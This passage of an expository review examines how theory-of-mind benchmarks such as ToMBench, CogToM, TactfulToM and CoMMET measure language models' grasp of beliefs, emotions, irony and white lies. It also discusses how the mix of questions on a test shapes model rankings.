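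The control stories showed another weakness. When the researchers asked what the speaker should not have said, only ChatGPT pointed out that nobody had said anything inappropriate. Every other model picked out a harmless remark or made one up.

When Shapira and colleagues let ChatGPT give longer, free-form answers, 18 of 20 contained the correct response and all 20 sounded persuasive, but all 20 also hedged, so a generous reader could find whichever answer they expected. The researchers compare this to the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a machine with understanding because it replies fluently. The effect is a problem for any test that people score from free text, but it has little influence on a false-belief question with two hiding places.

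The researchers also asked four models to write their own faux pas stories. ChatGPT produced eight, and the other three produced none. But ChatGPT always stated outright that the speaker didn't know the crucial fact, for example by writing that the speaker did not realise a certain woman was a guest at the party. When the researchers told it to leave this implicit, it either changed nothing or deleted the sentence, and without that sentence the story no longer made sense.

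### White lies in conversation

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand white lies in longer conversations. ToMBench had only 20 questions on white lies, too few for a reliable score. TactfulToM has about 6,700 questions on 100 conversations, which GPT-4o wrote in stages under human supervision.

Each conversation is built around a truth, a lie and a real reason for the lie. Someone who wants to turn down an invitation without hurting a friend might say they have a restaurant reservation. The friend hears only the lie. An accomplice may know the whole plan, and an observer may know the truth but not the reason for the lie. Characters come and go during the conversation, so the model has to track who heard what, as it would in a false-belief story. It also has to answer questions about the lie, such as whether the statement is true, why the speaker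 made it and who could tell it was a lie.

People scored above 85% on every type of question. Even the best of the nine models got fewer than half of the cases right, which required recognising both that the statement was false and why the speaker had made it. The human scores may be a little high, because they come from only 12 people on 15 sets of questions, and nine of those people had already worked as annotators on the project.

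Models did worse at recognising the lie when the conversation gave them less help:

| What the conversation reveals | GPT-4o recognises the lie | DeepSeek-V3 recognises the lie | GPT-4o identifies the motive | DeepSeek-V3 identifies the motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker has no reservation | 79% | 79% | 56% | 88% |
| The speaker has not decided what to do tonight | 70% | 52% | 59% | 67% |
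| Nothing about the speaker's plans | 61% | 35% | 43% | 65% |

When somebody says that there is no reservation, a model can find the lie by noticing a contradiction. Otherwise it has to infer the lie from the speaker's wish to avoid hurting a friend. Judging by the percentages, the three groups probably contained only 34, 27 and 23 conversations, so small differences mean little, but DeepSeek-V3's fall from 79% to 35% is too large to dismiss.

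The models also did well on lies familiar from ordinary life, such as telling a child that Santa is real. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models recognised these lies from general knowledge instead of following the conversation.

Keeping track of beliefs was not enough to understand the lies. In conversations that revealed the truth, GPT-4o answered 69% of second-order belief questions correctly but correctly listed the people who could detect the lie only 9% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 scored 63% and 26%. Some of the gap arises because a list is harder to get right than a multiple-choice question, but humans scored above 85% on the same list questions.

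The models also looked better at explaining motives when they had multiple-choice options. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right motive 75% of the time, but when it had to write its own explanation, it scored between 26% and 36%, depending on the scoring method. Liu and colleagues' scoring methods automatically matched each explanation to the closest option, so some good explanations in unusual words may have been marked wrong. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

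### Whether understanding irony requires theory of mind

According to Grice, a listener understands an implicature by working out the speaker's intentions. But someone who has often heard people say "some" when they mean "not all" might have learned that the word usually conveys this, and someone who hears "lovely weather" during a downpour may recognise a stock joke. The linguist Stephen Levinson argued that listeners draw inferences such as "some, so not all" by default and abandon them only when the context conflicts with them.

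Some evidence for this view comes from autistic adults, who often find tests such as the Strange Stories and faux pas difficult. In 2009 Judith Pijnacker and colleagues asked 28 autistic adults to judge sentences such as "Some sparrows are birds", which is logically true but sounds wrong to anyone who takes "some" to imply "not all". As a group, they drew that inference as often as 28 non-autistic adults did.

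However, people can judge a sentence about sparrows using a learned convention alone, because no particular speaker's knowledge matters. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's experiment is a stricter test because it varies what the speaker knows while keeping the word the same. A listener could learn to set the convention aside when a speaker has not checked everything, but that already requires attention to what the speaker knows.

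Language models offer new evidence in the dispute because they are trained on enormous numbers of ironic remarks, hints and polite lies. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2023) found that the largest models interpreted non-literal language accurately and that their errors, like people's, tended to be literal readings. The paper suggests that such behaviour can emerge in models without explicitly added representations of mental states, though the models may have developed such representations during training. The models also tended to do poorly when a remark's meaning depended on somebody violating social expectations.

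Van Duijn and colleagues tested language models on altered versions of the Sally-Anne and Strange Stories tests, first changing the names and objects, then writing completely new stories of the same kinds. The changes lowered scores on Sally-Anne, especially on second-order questions, but had almost no effect on the larger chat models' scores on the Strange Stories, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that books and online forums contain plenty of irony, jokes and misunderstandings but give models less training in reasoning about people who move around and see different things.

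If they are right, false-belief stories may underestimate how well a model handles non-literal speech. Their result does not settle whether the models reason about speakers, because a model could also handle new stories by applying the many conventions it had learned.

ToMBench provides weak evidence that learned patterns matter. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about the same on belief questions in English (83%) and Chinese (84%), but on non-literal communication it scored 84% in English and only 73% in Chinese. The questions were translations of each other, so the characters' mental states were the same in both languages. However, an earlier version scored about 81% on the non-literal questions in both languages, so the gap may be specific to the November version.

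### Looking for shared components inside models

Researchers can also study the question by looking inside a model. If it uses some of the same internal components to reason about minds and to interpret speech, damaging those components should impair both abilities. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues tested this in *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026). They call interpreting meaning in context *pragmatic reasoning*.

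They began by comparing the scores of 48 models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 datasets of pragmatic reasoning. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than two tests of general language ability did. But the correlation could still arise because better models are better at most things.

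Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore looked for the relevant components in language models with a method from brain research. Neuroscientists compare brain activity while people read stories about false beliefs with activity while they read similar stories about outdated photographs. The researchers gave language models equivalent stories. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In a control story, a printed bus schedule is out of date. Other sets covered economic games, moral intentions and the difference between literal, ironic and deceitful remarks. GPT-5 generated the stories from published examples.

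For each of 20 models, the researchers then did the following:

1. They recorded the activity of the model's units, the individual numbers that each layer passes to the next.
2. They picked out the units that responded most differently to the mental-state stories and the control stories, up to 1% of the total.
3. They switched those units off by setting them to zero, and tested the model again.
4. For comparison, they switched off the same number of units that had shown hardly any difference.

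Switching off the mental-state units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning more than switching off the comparison units did. It did not clearly lower scores on general language tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning share components.

On the scale of the researchers' statistical analysis, switching off the mental-state units lowered performance by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatic reasoning. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from switching off the comparison units. The researchers also could not show that losing the mental-state units harmed pragmatic reasoning more than it harmed general language ability.

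The effect came mainly from units found with the false-belief stories and the economic games. Units found with the ironic and deceitful remarks, which seem the most relevant to pragmatic reasoning, did not have the predicted effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling. One possible reason is that the model had to label those remarks as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, whereas in the other sets it had to complete a sentence about the story.

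The shared units may not be specific to reasoning about minds, either. Switching off the units from the false-belief stories and the games also impaired entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to objects in a text. Predicting where Sally will look for her marble requires tracking the marble, and understanding why Lisa's remark is a faux pas requires tracking Jill's curtains. The study's results could therefore reflect either a shared ability to reason about minds or a shared ability to keep track of the facts in a story.

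## Whether a belief score can stand in for the other mental states

If all seven categories depended on a single ability, researchers could measure it with whichever questions were easiest to write and score, and belief questions would be a sensible choice. The evidence is mixed. Some patients with brain damage have trouble understanding other people's feelings but not their beliefs, while language models that do well on theory-of-mind questions also tend to do well at interpreting speech. A more direct test is to ask the same people or models about several kinds of mental state and see whether their scores correlate.

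### How closely the tests agree in people

We have good reason to expect belief scores to agree with scores for other mental states. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (2024) points out that even a simple false-belief story involves a network of mental states. Sally looks for her marble because she wants it. She looks in the basket because she believes it is there, and she believes that because of what she saw. When she finds the basket empty, she will be surprised and disappointed. Someone who understands how these states fit together should be able to answer questions about any of them.

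Kate Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay tested this expectation in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019) by giving a varied set of tests to preschoolers, school-aged children and adults. The measures were unrelated in all three groups, according to *Lab Paper Accepted!*, an announcement from Warnell's laboratory at Texas State University. Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues, in *Advanced scaling and modeling of children's theory of mind competencies*, give some details for children aged four and six, whose false-belief scores had no significant association with their understanding of hidden emotions, with the faux pas test or with the Eyes test, in which people see a photograph of someone's eyes and choose a word for what that person is thinking or feeling.

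Tests that don't measure false belief also correlate weakly with each other. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, report an average correlation of 0.089 between the Eyes test of emotion and the Strange Stories test of non-literal speech, across 27 samples. The square of that correlation is about 0.008, so scores on one test would account for less than 1% of the variation in scores on the other. An emotion test may therefore be as poor a substitute for a test of non-literal speech as a belief test is.

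Low correlations do not prove that the abilities are separate, because unreliable tests also produce them. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people instead of luck. In classical test theory:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the scores will have a correlation of only 0.3. But there is a limit to how much low reliability can explain. For a true correlation of 0.5 to shrink to 0.089, both tests would need a reliability of about 0.18, which would make them nearly useless for comparing individuals.

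Ceiling effects weaken correlations too. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) reviewed 273 studies that used 75 measures with adults. It found that ceiling effects were common, few studies reported evidence of reliability or validity, and measures were inconsistently related to each other. Many of the tests came from research on children or were meant to distinguish clinical groups from everyone else, so they were unlikely to detect differences among healthy adults.

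These findings are compatible with the scale that Wellman and Liu devised for preschoolers, whose tasks children pass in a fairly regular order as they get older. Later work extended the scale to sarcasm, which 41% of typically developing children between seven and a half and eleven and a half understood, and found that older children passed more steps. Two abilities can both improve with age without being correlated among children of the same age. For example, children's feet and vocabularies both grow, but a seven-year-old with big feet does not usually know more words than other seven-year-olds.

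### Tests that may not require thinking about minds

The correlations may also be low because many of the tests don't measure theory of mind. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent another person's mental state, and some do not require representing any mental state. In their view, many of the tests measure simpler processes instead.

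On the Eyes test, for example, someone could learn that narrowed eyes go with the word "suspicious" and do well without considering what the person in the photograph suspects. If one test mostly measures recognition of faces and another mostly measures vocabulary or memory for stories, we should expect their scores to correlate weakly. The low correlations would then reflect differences between the tests, and we still wouldn't know whether reasoning about minds is one ability or several.

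False-belief questions have a similar weakness. The editorial *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* describes a study in which Pesch and colleagues gave 85 four- and five-year-olds the usual false-belief tasks, true-belief tasks, and harder false-belief tasks with three or four possible answers. The children did worse on the true-belief tasks and the harder false-belief tasks than on the usual ones. When they failed the harder tasks, they more often chose an irrelevant option, such as a container that had never held the object, than the object's real location. Pesch and colleagues concluded that the results support William Fabricius's explanation that children consider what Sally has seen instead of what she believes.

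### ToMBench and the robot that had never seen a flower

ToMBench (2024) was an early attempt to test language models on most of the ATOMS categories. Chen and colleagues wrote 2,860 multiple-choice questions covering 31 abilities but left out percepts, which they thought required pictures. The table gives the results in English.

| Category | Average of ten models | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) |
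|---|---|---|
| Non-literal communication | 61.9% | 84.0% |
| Emotions | 60.1% | 75.7% |
| Intentions | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| Beliefs | 58.0% | 82.8% |
| Desires | 53.4% | 69.7% |
| Knowledge | 34.0% | 52.1% |

GPT-4's belief score was close to its scores on intentions and non-literal communication, but it was 13 points higher than its score on desires and 31 points higher than its score on knowledge. People scored 89% on beliefs and 82% on knowledge, so the knowledge questions were not much harder for them. GPT-4 did better than people on the standard false-belief task, although it scored ten points lower than they did across all eight of the benchmark's tasks. Chen and colleagues think it did better on false-belief stories because these follow strict templates and models have seen many published examples.

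One kind of knowledge question was especially difficult for GPT-4. In one example, a robot named Tinklo lives on a space station without plants and knows nothing about them. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends down, like a flower in the wind, and the test-taker has to say what it might be imitating. "Sunflowers" is wrong because Tinklo has never heard of them. People answered 93.3% of such questions correctly, while two versions of GPT-4 scored 26.7% and 3.3%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the second version evidently kept making the same mistake, probably by choosing whatever most resembled the movement. There were probably only about 30 of these questions, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be luck.

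When Chen and colleagues counted a story as correct only if every question about it was answered correctly, people's scores fell by 13.6 points and every model's fell by at least 20. This widened the gap between people and the best model from 10 points to 16.

### CogToM's surprising order

CogToM, published in January 2026, is much larger. Tong and colleagues adapted or invented 46 tasks, each with 54 to 130 scenes, and tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Overall accuracy rose from about 45–55% for Meta's Llama 2 models to more than 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max.

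Emotions, desires and non-literal communication, which research focused on belief tends to neglect, were among the models' best categories on CogToM, with most scores between 80% and 95%. Percepts were by far the worst, with a median of about 20%, and scores on beliefs and knowledge varied widely from model to model.

GPT-5.1 shows the same pattern within a single model. It scored 96% on hidden emotions, which children typically understand late, but only 62% on the see-know task, which is about who has learned something by seeing it. An older model, Qwen-7B-Chat, almost reversed the order of children's development. Its scores rose from 5% to 71% across six tasks arranged from the earliest that children master to the latest. Tong and colleagues compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa.

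If these results are right, we can't tell from a model's belief score how it will do on percepts or hidden emotions. But the results don't support the stronger complaint about belief tests, that models which pass them are generally hopeless at feelings and jokes.

Results also varied widely within categories. The average for desires was about 95% on one task and about 60% on another. In an example of the easier task, Tom is thinking about how to spend some money he found when his aunt asks him to help pick apples. Asked what he will do afterwards, the model should answer that he will go to the shop. The harder task is a written version of the broccoli and crackers experiment. Ayaka tastes three foods, calls only the broccoli delicious and asks for more. In the story, "you" (the model) prefer cookies, but the right answer is to give Ayaka broccoli. Llama 2 7B got fewer than 20% of these questions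 right.

Ayaka states her preference outright, so it is no harder to find than Tom's plan, but her story also includes a tempting wrong answer, the food that "you" like. A high average for desires therefore partly reflects how many of the questions have no tempting wrong answer. More than half of CogToM's desire questions belong to a task about people with different wishes. A typical question asks where Luna will take her family to eat after she says that she wants hotpot.

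### Why the order may be misleading

The difficulty of the tasks could also explain much of the difference between categories. Tong and colleagues separate tasks used in earlier language-model benchmarks from 18 new ones. Models answered most questions on the existing tasks with 90–100% accuracy, but average accuracy was below 60% for many questions on the new tasks. The existing and new tasks were not evenly spread across the categories.

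| Category | New tasks | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0 of 9 | Mostly 80–95% |
| Non-literal communication | 1 of 7 | Mostly 80–95% |
| Desires | 2 of 5 | Mostly 80–95% |
| Knowledge | 3 of 5 | Varied widely |
| Beliefs | 4 of 6 | Varied widely |
| Percepts | 2 of 2 | Median of about 20% |

Models score highest in the categories with the fewest new tasks. Models might look much weaker on emotions if Tong and colleagues had invented several new emotion tasks, and much stronger on beliefs if they had kept only the standard belief tasks.

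Using GPT-5.1 to help write the test may have widened this gap, because a language model is likely to write situations that are familiar to language models. GPT-5.1 expanded the researchers' examples into full sets of questions for most of the tasks, and graduate students checked the answers. It could not write acceptable questions for two of the hardest tasks. For the one on inferences from words such as "some", a researcher had to correct the numbers by hand. For the one on how a table looks from a different side, the model failed completely, so the researchers took five of their own examples and had a program swap the names of the objects.

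That second task supplied 300 of the 500 questions in the two percept tasks, so the poor result on percepts depends heavily on variations of five puzzles. In one of them, you stand in front of a square table with a pencil at the near left corner, a mouse at the near right, a water bottle at the far left and an apple at the far right. Xiao Zhou, standing on your left, sees the water bottle and the pencil in the nearer row, from left to right, and the apple and the mouse in the farther row. One of the wrong options describes your own view of the table, which may help explain how models could score below the 25% expected from guessing.

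The other percept task uses a die with a picture on each face. You see the sun on one side, and the model has to work out what somebody standing opposite sees. In both tasks, a camera could take the other person's place without changing the answer. The questions test whether a model can rotate a scene, which it could do without any idea that people have minds. Yeung and colleagues excluded studies from their review if the task required only this kind of rotation. The percept results show a real weakness, but they are poor evidence that the weakness is in theory of mind.

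The see-know task is closer to the subject. In one example, Kazuha shows some people a picture of a maple tree with treasure under it. Shogun leaves, Kokomi comes in, and Kazuha shows a picture of a cherry tree that also has treasure under it. Ayaka sees both pictures, and Yoimiya sleeps throughout. The model has to say who would dig under each tree. Belief benchmarks since bAbI have also required models to track who saw what, but with fewer people to follow. GPT-5.1's score of 62% is therefore also a reason not to assume that models have mastered the skills behind belief questions.

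The instructions probably made this task harder. Tong and colleagues told the models to answer with only a letter, without reasoning or explanation. Most people would need a moment to work out who had been in the room, but they might recognise at once that a boy who laughs along while his class mocks his essay is really sad. ToMBench suggests that reasoning matters more for some categories than others. When Chen and colleagues told their ten models to think step by step, the average score in English rose from 34.0% to 40.8% on knowledge but fell slightly on emotions and beliefs. Those models are old, but the result is a reason to distrust comparisons between categories when models aren't allowed to reason.

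Finally, the medians and averages give a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023 the same weight as GPT-5.1, so they describe the history of language models better than the abilities of any recent one.

### Newer models with nearly equal belief scores

*CoMMET* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and its design avoids some of CogToM's problems. Models answer in their own words, and the stories unfold over several turns, with feedback on earlier answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the answers. The 591 stories are based on a set of tasks that psychologists use with children, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new versions. People checked all of them and corrected about two-thirds of the pictures.

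The table shows the share of stories on which a model answered every question correctly. It covers only stories whose text contains all the information needed to answer, with pictures added as illustrations. The "moral" column is for stories about blame, which also involve beliefs and knowledge.

| | Beliefs | Intentions | Percepts | Beliefs and desires combined | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
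| Llama 3.2 11B | 64% | 48% | 29% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 24% | 43% | 38% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 43% | 100% | 14% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% | 62% | 90% | 43% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 86% | 95% | 57% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 62% | 81% | 29% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 29% | 90% |
| People | 84% | 67% | 88% | 25% | 77% |

Five models scored between 94% and 98% on beliefs, but their scores ranged from 43% to 95% on intentions and from 60% to 90% on moral stories. On beliefs, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was level with Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly above GPT-5.4, but on intentions it was far behind both. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 21 stories each for intentions, percepts and the combined category, so a difference of five points is a single story, but the gap between 43% and 95% is 11 stories.

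The two Llama models had much lower belief scores and also did badly on percepts and moral stories, but they scored between 81% and 100% on simple stories about emotions and desires. A low belief score was therefore a sign that a model had trouble with complicated stories, but the model could still recognise what somebody wanted or felt.

CoMMET also supports the suspicion that CogToM's percept questions were unusual. On these stories, the five stronger models scored between 81% and 100% on percepts. They had more trouble when they needed information from a picture. On percept stories with that requirement, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61% and GPT-5.4 scored 54%, compared with 69% for people. On intentions, the two models scored 27% and 24%, compared with 40% for people.

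One of the picture stories, a variation on the grandfather and the apples, shows how a mistake about what someone sees can lead to a mistake about what they intend. Marie asks her father for "the big cookie", but he cannot see the largest of the three, so he packs the medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the largest. When the researchers told the models which cookie he had packed and asked why, they invented a sensible motive, such as that the largest cookie was too big for a snack. A reader who saw only that explanation might think the models had understood the father.

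### How the mix of questions decides the ranking

When a benchmark reports a single score, which model ranks higher can depend on the mix of questions. Suppose model A answers 90% of belief questions and 50% of other questions correctly, while model B answers 75% of belief questions and 95% of the others. Model A has the higher overall accuracy only if more than three quarters of the questions are about belief.

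| Mix of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 on beliefs, 20 on everything else | 72 + 10 = 82 | 60 + 19 = 79 |
| 50 on beliefs, 50 on everything else | 45 + 25 = 70 | 37.5 + 47.5 = 85 |

Neither model has changed, but A wins by three points on the first test and loses by 15 on the second. If w is the share of questions about beliefs, the two models tie when:

90w + 50(1 − w) = 75w + 95(1 − w)

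This gives w = 0.75, so model A comes first when more than three-quarters of a test's questions are about beliefs, and model B comes first when fewer are.

Belief is the largest category even in the broad benchmarks, with 31% of the questions in ToMBench and 24% in CogToM. Giving every category equal weight would not be neutral either, because in CogToM the puzzles about dice and tables would count as much as all the questions about emotions. The right weights depend on what the model is for. A program that moderates arguments between flatmates needs to recognise irony and resentment, while a robot that fetches things needs to work out what people can see from where they are. Separate scores for each category would let users choose their own weights.

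### The case for concentrating on belief

Researchers who focus on belief have three good arguments for doing so: belief questions have clear answers, their stories can be written to control for shortcuts, and the questions are easy to make harder.

The argument about clear answers is strongest for the simplest stories. CogToM's annotators worked in pairs without seeing each other's answers, so their agreement can serve as a check.

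| Task | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|
| False belief about contents | 96.5% |
| False belief about location | 96.3% |
| Second-order false belief in everyday stories | 71.7% |
| Misunderstandings caused by a false belief | 73.3% |
| Sarcasm | 99.0% |
| White lies | 96.1% |
| Moral emotions | 100% |
| Hidden emotions | 86.0% |
| Two people's opposite feelings about one event | 79.7% |

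Annotators agreed about sarcasm and white lies as often as about the Smarties tube, and they disagreed most about complicated beliefs. The researchers measured this agreement before correcting the faulty questions, and multiple-choice options can make an unclear situation look clear. Still, a story's simplicity and the quality of its options seem to affect agreement at least as much as whether the question is about a belief.

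Tests of other mental states can also include controls. For emotions, the different versions of Ella the elephant's story can serve the same purpose as the true-belief question in Sally's story. Such controls are less common in emotion benchmarks, but researchers could add them.

The argument about difficulty is harder to counter. A researcher can make a belief question more difficult by adding people, events or nested beliefs, and a program can still calculate the answer. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by reversing the task in ExploreToM's stories. The model is given a goal, such as making Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is in the box, instead of being asked what a character believes. It has to achieve the goal by sending characters in and out of rooms and moving things.

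Slater and colleagues began with 24 basic goals, each pairing one of six patterns of true and false belief with one of four kinds of fact, such as where an object or a person is. They combined up to three basic goals to make harder ones, then set all the goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of the six models to outperform the human participants, who had first passed two simple tasks.

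Models and people were less successful at creating false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high, so an 80% success rate on true-belief goals would correspond to about 40% on false-belief goals. Its odds of creating a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of correctly answering questions about the same beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well at creating false beliefs and answering questions about them.

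This comparison was possible because a program could check whether Sally ended up with the intended belief. It would be harder for a program to check whether a plan had made Nadia feel appreciated. This makes belief useful for studying how models reason about a mental state and act on it, even if the results do not carry over to feelings.

### Whether breadth is the right remedy

Some critics are more concerned about what a correct answer proves, whichever mental state the question is about. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that researchers who say a model has theory of mind might mean either that it gives the same answers as people or that it reaches them by a similar mental computation. Hu and colleagues recommend paying more attention to the computation.

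Two models might both predict that Nadia will look in the fridge, one by tracking what she has seen and the other by always choosing the first place mentioned in the story. They match people's behaviour equally well on this question, but only the first resembles people in how it works. Adding questions about Nadia's mood would compare more kinds of answers, but the second model might have a shortcut for those too. A test can therefore cover many mental states without being valid, or be valid but cover only belief.

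Another criticism comes from Matthew Riemer and colleagues, who argued in a 2025 position paper that theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models. Yadav and colleagues take from that paper a distinction between *literal* theory of mind, which they explain as inferring what somebody thinks or wants, and *functional* theory of mind, which is using that information. Most of the questions in ToMBench and CogToM test only the literal kind.

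Yuling Gu and colleagues created SimpleToM, the set of stories that includes the mouldy crisps, to measure this gap. They found that leading models could reliably tell what a character knew but often failed to predict what the character would do. A model might say that Mary does not know about the mould and then predict that she will put the can back. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in conversations where one person recommends something to another.

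This gap appears within a single category, so a benchmark covering all seven categories would not reveal it if models only had to name each state. Likewise, testing whether a model can predict what Mary will do would not show whether it can tell that she was joking.

Test questions also remove the need to recognise that somebody's state of mind matters. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether to think about another person's mind, and how deeply, and then making the right inference. When Nadia tells Tom that it is cold, he has to realise without being asked that her remark calls for interpretation. If a benchmark question is "What does Nadia want Tom to do?", the model only has to make the inference.

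Results from a game support the idea that the first step matters. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, language models played an employee who repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk, against an algorithm playing an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The algorithm adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, not significantly different from the human players' average. The model had no training in between, so it was evidently already able to play well but did not do so until it was told to make the prediction.

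However, the same instruction raised the average payoff of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though it correctly predicted the employer's choices less than half the time. Accurate predictions cannot explain this improvement, so a model can also do better on a test of behaviour for reasons unrelated to understanding the other player.
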